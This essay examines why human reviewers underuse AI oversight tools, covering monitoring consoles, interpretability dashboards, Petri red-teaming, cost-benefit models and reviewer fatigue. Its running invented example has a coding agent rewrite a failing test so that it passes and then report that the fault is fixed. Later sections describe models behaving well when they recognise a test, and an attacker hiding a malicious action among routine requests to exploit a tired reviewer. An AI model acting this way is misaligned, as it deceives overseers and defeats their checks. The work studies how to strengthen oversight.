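# Why human overseers underuse the oversight tools they are given

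## The tools reviewers are given and what counts as underusing them

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. A reviewer is a person whose job is to do this. Some reviewers read the logs of a new model inside an AI company. Others work in hospitals, banks or government offices and check decisions that a system proposes.

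An AI system's output alone often gives a reviewer too little evidence, so developers supply oversight tools, software that provides more. A monitoring console shows records of what a system did, an interpretability dashboard shows some of what happened inside the model as it did so, and red-teaming software tests how a model behaves in staged situations. Reviewers often leave these tools closed or use only their simplest functions. Proposed reasons include production bias, the tendency to get on with a task instead of learning a better way to do it, and skill plateaus, where performance stops improving despite continued practice. Much of the evidence comes from people in related jobs, and comparatively little from AI safety reviewers.

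An invented case shows what each tool offers. A company asks an AI coding agent to repair a payment program that keeps failing one of its automatic tests. After sixty steps, the agent reports that it has fixed the fault and that all tests pass. The tests do pass, but only because the agent rewrote the failing test at step 41 so that it could no longer fail. The payment program still has the fault. This is a silent defect, meaning one that triggers no error message and gets through the checks provided. An automatic monitor gives the transcript (the full record of the session) a suspicion score of 7 out of 10, and the transcript goes into a reviewer's queue.

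### Monitoring consoles

Reviewers see flags on a console, which typically lists one session per row with a score and a short summary. Automatic scanners fill in the rows. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), developers can add a scanner that reads transcripts for signs of reward hacking (earning a high score by a route nobody intended) or evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested). The UK AISI explains that scanning turns unstructured transcripts into structured data, which reviewers can read quickly.

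Each row has a full record behind it, often collapsed. The software vendor LangWatch documents a collapsed view that shows each step's name, duration and any error message, but shows prompts and tool outputs only when a step is expanded. LangWatch built that view for an AI judge, but consoles for people commonly collapse long records in a similar way.

A reviewer who looks quickly at the payment session therefore sees a score of 7, the words "possible reward hacking" and sixty steps without an error mark. Step 41 appears as "edit file", a routine action for a coding agent. Thorough use means unfolding step 41, comparing the test before and after the edit, and then running the original test on the supposedly repaired program. That run provides diagnostic evidence, meaning that its result would be different if the fault were present. Running the rewritten test again does not, since it passes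 whether or not the payment program works.

### Interpretability dashboards

A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't interpret just by reading them. Many dashboards use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation *h* as *b* + *Dz*, where *b* is a constant, the columns of *D* are the dictionary's entries, or features, and *z* is a list of mostly zeros showing how strongly each feature is active. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as mathematics or spelling mistakes.

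Neuronpedia, a public website for this kind of research, has a page for each feature that shows the passages that activate it most, the words it makes more likely, how often it is active, and a box for trying new text. A language model usually writes the label at the top left. For many features, Neuronpedia showed the top passages to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked what the feature seemed to be about. Other interfaces start from a document. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool for recognising machine-written prose that puts cards with feature descriptions beside the text and shades each word by how strongly a feature activates on it.

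Suppose the reviewer loads the agent's closing message into a dashboard of this sort, and the words "all tests pass" activate a feature labeled "concealment". That label is only a hypothesis about the feature, so it doesn't establish that the model knew it was deceiving someone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats feature descriptions as hypotheses and ranks the evidence for them. Support is weak when a label rests on selected activating examples, moderate when the description predicts which unseen passages will and will not activate the feature, and stronger when it comes from counterexamples, near-miss cases and distinguishing the feature from similar ones. The reviewer should therefore enter some honest reports of passing tests. If the feature activates on those too, it probably tracks a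 stock phrase.

The absence of a highlight is no more reliable than a highlight. *DECODE* (2026), a study of faults in automatic labelling, describes "feature absorption", in which a feature appears to track a concept but, in arbitrary cases, a different feature fires instead. An inactive "concealment" feature therefore would not show that the agent concealed nothing. Even if a label is accurate, the feature may not have affected what the model wrote. To find out, a reviewer would have to alter the feature, see what changes and rule out side effects of the alteration, which few reviewers outside research teams could do. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) maps the existing interfaces to model internals and finds that most serve expert auditors and few support lay users.

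### Red-teaming software

The console and the dashboard both cover a session that has already happened. To learn whether step 41 was a one-off, the reviewer needs new sessions, which red-teaming software produces. Red-teaming means attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic first developed, automates much of the work. An auditor model reads a "seed", a paragraph describing a situation to test, then invents the users and tools and holds a conversation with the target model. A judge model scores the result.

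The current version of Petri, which Meridian Labs develops with the UK AISI's red team, comes with over 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default run allows up to 30 turns per seed, typically takes a few hours and costs a non-trivial amount in model fees. The viewer lists every conversation with scores from 1 to 10. Clicking on one opens the transcript as the target model saw it, and a separate view adds the auditor's reasoning and the branches it abandoned. The judge also writes a summary, a justification for its scores and a set of highlights, all citing numbered messages.

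Meridian Labs' manual, *Interpreting Results*, says that a reader should be able to follow an audit from the highlights alone. It also tells readers to check the scores for the audit's quality before anything else, because a clumsy scenario or a target that recognised the test can make every other number meaningless. If those scores look poor, it tells readers to open the transcript.

In the payment case, the reviewer might write a seed about a coding job with a test that is hard to pass, and run it twenty times. The average score for concerning behaviour is 2, and a reviewer who stops there would conclude that the agent rarely cheats. But fourteen of the twenty runs also have high evaluation-awareness scores, so the agent may have behaved well in those runs because it recognised that it was being tested. The reviewer then has to write a more realistic seed and start again. The reviewer also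 needs to check the judge. In Petri's earlier documentation, Safety Research advises anyone who adds custom dimensions to compare a sample of transcripts with their scores by hand, since a judge model may interpret the criteria differently than intended. Anthropic found the tools most valuable when people tracked the scores and also read the transcripts carefully.

### Underuse, misreading and leaving a tool closed for good reason

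Underuse means using a tool less often or less fully than would be worthwhile for the people who rely on the review. In the payment case, those people are the company and its customers. The definition covers only some of the ways a tool can fail to help them.

A reviewer who approves the repair based on the agent's closing message, without opening the record, has underused the console, because a few minutes spent on step 41 would have changed the decision. A reviewer who opens the console but only reads the summary and reruns the rewritten test has also underused it. This second case is shallow use, which means opening a tool but reading only its default view, or running checks that could not reveal the fault.

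Misreading is a different failure. A reviewer might unfold step 41, study the edit and mistake it for a legitimate correction of a badly written test. The evidence was already on the screen, so more time with the same display might not have helped. Misreading and shallow use often occur together. Someone who stops at the label "concealment" has stopped early and may also have believed a false label. *DECODE* notes that the automatic explainers that write such labels are prone to unfaithful explanations.

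Reviewers may also leave a tool closed because it would add little. Once the reviewer has seen the original test fail, the decision on the repair is settled, and an hour with feature labels would not change it. Whether a tool is worth opening depends on how much time and effort it takes and how likely it is to change the decision. Reviewers also can't assume that more explanation means better judgment. Huang and colleagues note that earlier explanation tools often made a negligible difference to over-reliance, task performance or how well people's trust matched a system's actual reliability. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight among its "flawed assumptions".

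A click log can show that a reviewer never opened a dashboard, but it cannot alone show whether this was neglect or a sensible choice. It is also a poor guide to what a reviewer understood after opening one.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

A monitor makes an error when it fails to flag a transcript that contains a fault (a miss) or flags a sound one (a false alarm). A flag on a faulty transcript is a hit. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain a fault. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts, 1 percent of which contain a fault, and the monitor flags 90 percent of the faulty transcripts and 5 percent of the sound ones.

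| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (correctly passed) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 percent, point to a real fault, even though the monitor is decent. Sound transcripts outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound transcripts produces far more false alarms than hits. If only 0.1 percent of transcripts were faulty, the same monitor would produce 9 hits and about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in fifty would be real.

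So a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 85 percent of the time. Experience may do little to correct the habit, because silent defects give no sign that they were missed. The monitor's 10 misses never enter the queue, so only someone who samples unflagged sessions will find them. Reviewers also miss faults. If a reviewer who reads only summaries recognises 60 of the 90 real faults in the queue, the monitor and reviewer together catch 60 in 100.

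Lowering the score at which the monitor raises a flag reduces misses but gives reviewers more to check. *Spatial Action Review* (2026) describes a dashboard with a chart that shows the tradeoff between admitted risk and review effort as a supervisor moves the threshold. The paper is about electron microscopy, but an AI safety team faces the same tradeoff when it sets a flagging threshold.

### Automation bias, complacency and the ironies of automation

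Two terms from research on automated systems describe how people respond to such numbers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A reviewer who has read the edit at step 41 and still approves the repair because the summary calls the session successful shows automation bias. One who has stopped unfolding records because the last two hundred were fine may be complacent, depending on how much checking the system warrants. A very reliable system in a low-stakes job warrants little, so a reviewer who does little checking there is doing nothing wrong.

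The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" why automation tends to put people in this position. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator with the rest, which is mostly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator also no longer does the work by hand and loses the skill needed to take over, so automation calls for more training where managers might expect to need less.

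Bainbridge's paper is an argument about industrial plant and similar machinery, not an experiment on AI reviewers, but the division of labour is much the same. The coding agent writes the program, the monitor reads the transcripts, and the reviewer gets a long queue of mostly false alarms about code the reviewer did not write.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software for ranking job applicants and AI components of some regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation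 bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The stated reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly,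 although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same two starting dates.

Neither Article 14 nor the duty to assign overseers specifies how often or how fully overseers must use the tools. An organisation can buy a console, appoint a competent person to watch it and still not know whether that person ever expands a record. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

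## Why busy people stop learning their software

The best-known account of why software users stop improving is "Paradox of the Active User", a 1987 chapter by John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, two IBM researchers who studied people learning word processors. Carroll and Rosson observed that people have considerable trouble learning to use computers, and that their skill then levels off at a mediocre standard even though they keep using the machine. Bad design could explain some of this, but the researchers argued that part of it would remain even under good design because it comes from how people go about learning.

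A person who opens a word processor usually wants to write a letter rather than to learn the program. Carroll and Rosson called this production bias. It helps the learner by providing a goal and a concrete reward, the finished page. But it also leaves them little reason to stop and study the program, so when an unfamiliar command would do a job better, they fall back on the commands they already know.

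Carroll and Rosson paired this with assimilation bias, the tendency to treat a new tool as if it worked like a familiar one. Someone who thinks of a word processor as a super typewriter can start typing within minutes, but won't learn from the comparison that one command can reformat every heading in a document, because a typewriter can't do that. Flemming, Bhavnani and John found the same problem among users of drafting software in *Mismatched Metaphor* (1997). The drafters treated the program like a T-square, the ruler they had used on paper, and so didn't discover powerful commands that had no manual equivalent.

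Carroll and Rosson thought the two biases reinforced each other, and called them trade-offs rather than design faults because each also helps people learn. A company that makes new staff finish a course before they write anything takes away the goal that motivated them. A program that works exactly like a typewriter is easy for beginners but offers them nothing better than a typewriter. Carroll's own training manuals accommodated production bias by giving learners real tasks at once. The chapter interprets observations of learners and does not establish how much of the levelling off each bias causes.

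### An architect who knew the command

In *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems*, Bhavnani and John (2000) quantify how such a plateau can harm a user's work. They analysed the work of an architect, L1, who had used the drafting program MicroStation for more than two years. In his drawing of ceiling panels, panel lines ran across 21 air vents, and he had to remove the parts inside the vents. He cut the lines one at a time with one tool, then used another to trim or extend each cut end to the vent's edge. The job took about half an hour. L1 overlooked some lines, repeatedly selected the wrong ones, and extended one line to the wrong place without noticing, so the finished drawing contained an error.

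MicroStation also had a "fence" command for selecting everything inside a boundary. L1 could have placed a fence around each vent and deleted the contents in one step. Bhavnani and John estimated the time saved with a GOMS model, which breaks a task into goals and small operations, such as pointing and clicking, and adds up a standard time for each operation. They predicted that using the fence would cut the time for a set of three vents by 71 percent. L1 had used the command several times in other tasks but did not use it here.

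The 71 percent is a prediction, since L1 never did the job the other way, and it applies to a simple, repetitive task. Bhavnani and John also calculated that nine other experienced users in the same office could have saved 40 to 75 percent of their time with similar methods. They cite a study by Lang and colleagues in which an experienced user repeated a drafting task after a brief discussion with an expert and took 67.5 percent less time. Some of that gain may have come from doing the task twice.

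The pattern appears outside drafting too. Nilsen and colleagues, whose results Bhavnani and John also report, followed business students who used the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 for 16 months. One task was to set five columns to one width and a sixth to another. The quick way is to set all the columns with one command and change the sixth with another. Only 2 of 14 students did this, and the other 12 set each column individually.

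Bhavnani and John thought that users know their tasks and the commands, but probably work inefficiently because nobody teaches them strategies for connecting the two. Only 2 of the 26 books on drafting software that they checked went beyond describing commands for simple tasks. They doubted that users don't care about efficiency. One architect told them, "Anything that saves time is of value to us." But the architects got little help at their office, where the manager did not use the program to draw, staff saw training as a once-in-a-lifetime requirement, and a rule stopped them from phoning the vendor with questions.

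The work gave them little feedback about their methods. On paper, a drafter who works in the wrong order visibly smudges the sheet. L1's drawing came out of the printer clean, so neither he nor his colleagues had a reason to ask how he had made it. Bhavnani and John had already concluded in *From Sufficient to Efficient Usage* (1997) that neither good design nor experience may be enough to guarantee efficient use.

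Bhavnani and John also considered whether L1's years at a drawing board had kept him from using the fence command. With a pencil and an eraser, it makes sense to erase ten lines and then redraw them all, because this saves switching tools. L1 did much the same on screen, where the computer could have handled all the lines together. If this explanation is right, he might have switched if reminded of the fence, but he would have learned nothing new from a manual listing the command.

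### Small rewards at every step

Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray gave more weight to how people choose between methods. In their 2004 paper, "Resolving the Paradox of the Active User", they looked for what people's inefficient methods have in common. Their data covered people with 20 and 40 hours of practice on one system and people with two years' experience on another, according to Gray and Veksler's *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines* (2005). Fu and Gray found that people persist with one method when a demonstrably more efficient one is available, a pattern they called stable suboptimal performance.

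The methods people preferred were general, so they worked in many situations, and interactive, so each step immediately changed something on the screen. The change confirms that the step worked and suggests what to do next. When L1 cuts and trims, for example, each click removes a piece of line and the next piece is in plain view, whereas a fence takes some setting up before anything disappears. Neth, Sims and Gray (2005), in *Melioration Despite More Information*, summarise the explanation as a cost-benefit trade-off that favours small incremental gains over methods that are more efficient overall. A person can end up working the slow way without ever deciding to, because the familiar step looks slightly better each time they choose what to do next.

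If people keep using a worse method mainly because they don't know a better one, they should switch once they learn it, but if quick rewards are the main reason, they may go back to the old one. Neth and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Yechiam and colleagues that found the second pattern among typists. People who had trained in touch-typing tended to go back to looking at the keys when the training ended and producing documents became their main aim.

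Neth and colleagues tested the conflict between quick and lasting rewards in an experiment. Twenty-two students pressed one of two buttons 500 times, and each press paid either 3 cents or nothing. The odds depended on *s*, the share of the last ten presses that went to a button called Max. Max paid out with probability 2*s*/3, and the other button, Mel, with probability 1/3 + 2*s*/3. Mel was therefore always worth one cent more on the next press. But choosing Max instead of Mel raised *s* by a tenth for the following ten presses, which was worth two cents in total. Always pressing Max would earn $10 on average, compared with $5 for always pressing Mel.

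The researchers told the students that the best strategy could earn $10. A screen also compared each student's recent winnings with what that strategy would have earned, every 10 presses for one group and every 100 for the other. The researchers found no effect from frequent comparisons, though they had been confident these would help. The groups earned $6.77 and $6.57 on average, and 19 of the 22 students clearly favoured Mel. Students pressed Max less often in the last hundred trials than in the first hundred.

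Unlike software users, though, these students could not look up a better method. The screen showed them that they were falling short but not how to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who must discover a method themselves than about people like the typists, who had already learned one.

Old habits can also persist because they do no harm. Gray and Veksler had 32 students program a simulated DVD recorder. In one version, students had to press a button above a column before they could change any setting in it, which added about 12 seconds per show. This delay was enough to make them work column by column, setting the start and end hours together, for example, instead of entering the whole start time and then the whole end time. Some students later moved to a version without the extra buttons. They kept working by column and were no slower than students who had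 never seen the buttons. An unchanged routine is therefore evidence of underuse only if another routine would have worked better.

### Why a better method starts out worse

Even people who try a better method may be discouraged when their performance drops at first. Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt described such drops in a 2017 article about plateaus, dips and leaps in performance. According to a National Academies biography of Gray, a dip sometimes means that a person is discovering or inventing a method, and a leap follows when they put it to use. Gray and Lindstedt regarded dips as periods of trial and error, and thought psychologists had neglected them.

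Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, traced one such dip in detail. Nine students each played 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress, a video game in which the player flies a ship, shoots at a fortress and deals with mines that chase the ship. The group's average score rose smoothly with practice, as textbooks predict, but none of the nine students' individual scores did.

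One player's score levelled off from the 15th to the 18th hour of play. In hour 19 the total score fell, along with shooting accuracy and the points for flying, although the player destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before. In hour 20 the score rose sharply. An obscure rule explains these changes. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine. The best players weaken the fortress, stop shooting, aim where the mine is likely to appear, and then destroy the mine and the fortress in quick succession. This tactic requires a different flight pattern. Destefano and Gray infer that the player spent hour 19 practising that pattern, which made the flying and shooting worse before the new tactic raised the score.

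The same player had tried a different tactic in game 74, destroying the fortress so quickly that mines had no time to appear. The score dropped by about 2,000 points, roughly 20 percent, and the player immediately gave the tactic up. That was a good decision, because players earn points from mines. But a good tactic that needs practice can cause a similar drop. Somebody with a queue of work, who doesn't see a score after each task as this player did after each game, has less evidence of whether a new method is working, and the old method is the safe choice.

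Destefano and Gray worked from game logs, so they had to infer the player's intentions, and players who spend 31 hours on one game may be more willing to experiment than most office workers. Their case shows how a better method can lower performance at first, but not how often a dip at work leads to improvement.

### Four hours to learn, two minutes saved

Busy people can easily fail to learn a tool that would save them time. In an invented example, an insurance clerk handles 30 claims a day at 16 minutes each, which fills an eight-hour day. A new search tool takes 4 hours to learn and saves 2 minutes per claim, or 60 minutes a day. The clerk recovers the learning time in 4 working days and is 16 hours ahead after 20 days of use.

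But the clerk deals with one claim at a time. The next claim takes 16 minutes with the old method, or 4 hours and 14 minutes if the clerk learns the tool first. The clerk recovers the time spent learning only after 120 claims, so stopping to learn is never worth it for any single claim. Learning also leaves 15 claims unfinished that day, which a supervisor who counts closed claims will notice.

An early dip in speed delays the benefit further. Suppose the first 30 claims with the tool each take 3 minutes longer than before because the clerk is hunting for the right fields. The clerk has now lost 240 + 90 = 330 minutes and needs another 165 claims, or five and a half days, to make up that time. That is still within seven working days of starting, but after the first day the clerk has only seen the tool make work slower.

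Assimilation bias can prevent a clerk from working out whether a new tool is worth the time to learn. A clerk who mistakes the tool for the old search box with a new design doesn't know it could save 2 minutes.

### From faster work to slower reviews

Unlike the clerk, a reviewer who learns an oversight tool often never gets back the time spent learning it. In the payment case, investigating step 41 takes longer than approving the repair from the summary. If a tool adds 2 minutes to each of 30 cases a day instead of saving 2 minutes, the reviewer spends 4 hours learning it and then an extra hour every day using it, so handling more cases only increases the time lost.

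The tool improves the quality of the reviewer's decisions. If about 15 percent of flags point to a real fault, 30 flagged transcripts contain four or five faults. A reviewer who recognises two-thirds of them from summaries and eight-ninths with the tool catches about one more fault a day. The company and its customers may find that well worth an hour of the reviewer's time, whether or not the reviewer benefits. Production bias should be a bigger obstacle here than in the clerk's office, because the tool won't save time even for a patient reviewer who calculates its benefits correctly.

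There are reasons to doubt this. Checking is the reviewer's job, so a conscientious reviewer may see a thorough investigation as part of the work. That may depend largely on whether the employer counts closed cases or faults found. Bhavnani and John also mention users who enjoy experimenting with software or compete with friends to find the fastest method, and AI safety teams may attract more of these people than an insurer does. Some functions of oversight tools, such as filters and searches, save reviewers time, and the original paradox applies unchanged to those.

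These studies covered office workers, architects, students, typists and game players, so applying their results to AI reviewers is an inference. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), which analyzes about 27,000 transcripts of people using AI, is somewhat closer to the reviewers' situation. Fluent users refined their goals as they went and assessed the output critically, while novices were more passive. Fluent users had more failures, partly because they took on more complex tasks, but their failures tended to be visible and were more likely to end in partial recovery. Novices more often had invisible failures, in which the conversation seemed to end successfully but had not met the user's goal.

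A novice in that position is a little like L1 with his clean printout, in that the people who check least also get the fewest signs that they should check more. But Potts and Sudhof studied ordinary users, whose job was not to review an AI system for someone else. Their comparison also doesn't show whether practice turns novices into fluent users or whether the two groups approached AI differently from the start.

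### What to expect among reviewers

If the account carries over, a new reviewer should settle on a few functions fairly early and stay with them, however much experience they gain. In usage logs, the share of records the reviewer unfolds, or the number of new tests they write, would level off while the caseload continues. Evidence against the prediction would be reviewers who kept taking up useful functions over the years without further training or a lighter load. Researchers would need to follow the same individuals, because curious reviewers may stay in the job longer and because a team average can hide one person's sudden improvement, as it did in Space Fortress. They would also need cases with known faults to test whether the neglected functions would have helped.

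Fu and Gray's explanation also implies that reviewers will often choose familiar, generic checks over specific ones, even when the generic check can't reveal the fault, as when the reviewer in the payment case reruns the rewritten test. A reviewer can rerun a test suite or search a transcript for a keyword in almost any case and get an answer at once. Writing a near-miss example to test a feature label, or a Petri seed for one suspicious behaviour, takes thought before it produces any result. Assimilation bias could also lead a former software tester to treat Petri as an ordinary test suite and read a low average score for concerning behaviour as a pass.

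An experiment could give reviewers several kinds of fault, each requiring a different check, and record whether their first check changes with the fault. It could also help show whether reviewers skip a check because they don't know how to do it or because they are drawn to quicker rewards. Reviewers who can't do the right check when asked need to learn it. More instruction is unlikely to be enough for those who can do it when asked but leave it out of their ordinary work, as the typists did with touch-typing.

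Pressure for throughput should make both problems worse, because a higher quota makes 4 hours of learning and a slow first week harder to fit in. A fall in thorough checking under pressure would not confirm this, because reviewers with twice the cases and the same hours have to spend less time on each, and they may be choosing sensibly where to spend it. A better test would be whether they return to thorough checking when the quota falls again. Reviewers who knew the thorough checks and only lacked time should return to them, while those who never learned them, or who have settled into the quicker routine, should keep checking quickly. If the whole team goes back to thorough checking within days, lack of time is the simpler explanation.

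## When skipping a tool is a reasonable choice, and what skipping costs

A reviewer may know how to use a dashboard and still leave it closed because the check isn't worth the time. This explanation attributes underuse to the time a check takes and the reviewer's incentives rather than to habit. Skipping the check can make sense for the reviewer, who would have to spend the time, and still be bad for the company and its customers, who suffer most of the damage from a missed fault.

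### Stopping at good enough

This explanation rests on bounded rationality, the idea that people choose as sensibly as their limited information and powers of calculation allow. The economist Herbert Simon described it in a Nobel lecture (1978). Classical economics assumed that people know all their options, can work out where each would lead, and can compare the results on one scale, but Simon thought most real decisions were too complex for this. Kaur and colleagues have since tested bounded rationality on people who use interpretability tools.

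Simon's best-known example of bounded rationality is satisficing, in which a person decides roughly how good an answer has to be, looks at options one by one, and takes the first that meets this standard. In the payment case, a reviewer whose standard is "the tests pass" reruns the tests and approves the repair. A reviewer who wants to see the original test pass has to go on to step 41. Both are satisficing, but the stricter standard exposes the fault. Simon added that standards rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce, so a reviewer with a long queue and little time will probably settle for weaker evidence.

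Simon had encountered the problem in 1934 and 1935, while studying Milwaukee's playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and agreed on their purpose, yet kept arguing over whether to spend money on maintenance or on supervising children's play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have moved money from one to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in one place as in the other. They couldn't, because nobody could measure the good. Simon concluded that when people can't connect a goal to their actions, they judge their decisions by a lesser goal that they can observe. Reviewers are in a similar position, because they can count closed cases but can't easily observe how much safer a check has made anyone.

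### What one look is worth

If somebody does know the numbers, a simple test shows whether opening a tool pays:

*p* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a case contains a fault, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the shares of faults the reviewer catches without and with the tool, *L* is the loss from a missed fault, and *c* is the time the tool takes.

Suppose that 0.5 percent of an agent's sessions contain a fault, and that a reviewer catches 30 percent of faults from the summaries alone and 70 percent with the tool. A missed fault loses the company 6,000 minutes of work, and the tool takes 6 minutes to use. Using the tool once saves the company an average of 0.005 × 0.4 × 6,000 = 12 minutes, twice the time it takes. But a reviewer who bears only a tenth of the loss, perhaps through rework and a worse appraisal, spends 6 minutes to save an average of 1.2.

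With these numbers, the company benefits from a look whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.25 percent, but the reviewer benefits only when it is above 2.5 percent. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, about 15 percent of flagged transcripts contained a fault, so looking at one is worth 36 minutes even to the reviewer, and both benefit. Only about 0.1 percent of unflagged transcripts contained a fault, so looking at one is worth 2.4 minutes to the company, less than the time it takes. Their interests conflict when the chance of a fault falls between the two thresholds, as in sessions with a middling suspicion score. The reviewer then has good reason not to open the tool, and the company loses as a result.

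The test doesn't count the benefit of reading a few unflagged sessions to see how much the monitor misses, which may be more useful than finding any single fault. It also leaves out the time it takes to learn the tool. If learning takes 4 hours, the company recovers that time after 40 cases, at a net gain of 6 minutes each, while the reviewer loses another 4.8 minutes on every case.

Reviewers also rarely know *p* or *d*₁, and silent defects make both hard to learn on the job. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. A reviewer can therefore skip the tool for reasons that make sense given what they know, but that rest on a wrong estimate.

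*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the conflict between worker and employer when a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In its illustrative example, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the burden of the worker's effort counts only 30 percent as much for the institution as for the worker. The AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. A worker of middling speed could catch a quarter of the AI's errors by checking as hard as possible. Compared with not checking, this would leave the worker 0.3 points worse off but the institution about 1.3 points better off. A lighter check wouldn't benefit this worker either, so the worker accepts whatever the AI produces.

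The model assumes that workers weigh their own effort correctly, without bias or laziness. It also implies that better AI may not solve the problem. When a system becomes more capable, people who are poor at checking can start handing over work they used to do themselves, and the institution can end up with worse results than before.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi used records of a clinician reading 38 patient cases to show how real data could supply the model's numbers. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's output on screen, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. A difference of two cases for one clinician proves very little, and the researchers offer it as a demonstration of the method, not a test of their theory.

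### What occasional, hurried use achieves

Companies sometimes buy a tool on the strength of what it does for someone who uses it properly and every time. The benefit they get depends on actual use:

*D* = *d*₀ + *u* × *q* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

*D* is the share of all faults that the reviewer catches, *u* is the share of cases in which the reviewer opens the tool, and *q* is the quality of use, from 0 for a look that adds nothing to 1 for thorough use. A reviewer who opens the tool in one case out of five and gets half its benefit has *u* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5. *D* then rises from 30 percent to 34 percent, far short of 70 percent.

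The table applies this to 10,000 sessions, 50 of which contain a fault.

| How the reviewer uses the tool | Share of faults caught | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| In one case out of five, at half quality | 34% | 17 | 33 |
| In every case, at half quality | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| In every case, thoroughly | 70% | 35 | 15 |

If each look takes 6 minutes, the occasional user spends 200 hours and prevents two misses, which saves 200 hours. Thorough use in every case would take another 800 hours and prevent 18 more misses, saving another 1,800 hours. A manager looking only at the occasional user's results could easily conclude that the tool is useless.

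The formula assumes that the reviewer opens the tool equally often for sound and faulty cases. A good reviewer or monitor selects faulty cases more often. If the one case in five where the reviewer opens the tool includes 80 percent of the faulty sessions, *u* should be 0.8, and detection reaches 46 percent with no extra time. The formula also assumes that misreading the tool does no harm, but a reviewer who misreads a dashboard may approve a case they would have rejected from the summary alone.

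### Reviewers who tire

The cost-benefit test applies to one case at a time, but each check also uses up attention that later cases may need. Approval fatigue occurs when a reviewer scrutinizes actions less closely after repeated requests to approve them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models its effect on a coding agent that must ask a person before taking risky actions. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets actions that score below a threshold proceed and escalates the rest to the reviewer.

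Fatigue enters through the reviewer's reliability, *r*, which is the chance of stopping a dangerous action:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, and *ℓ* is the number of escalations so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 escalations. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further escalation, reaching 50 percent at the 50th and 20 percent at the 65th, and then stays at 20 percent.

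If a guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones get through without review, but escalating too many wears the reviewer out on harmless requests. Suppose a guard escalates 25 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and lets two other dangerous actions through. The reviewer stops all 10. A more cautious setting escalates 40 more actions, including the two that got through before. If the 12 dangerous actions are spread evenly among the 65, the worn-out reviewer stops only about 9 of them.

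Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge, and found this pattern at every capacity tried. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best setting escalated 64 percent of the actions and let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57 percent. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 22 and 39 percent. An attacker could exploit the effect by hiding one malicious action among routine requests. Against a guard that escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 routine requests gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success.

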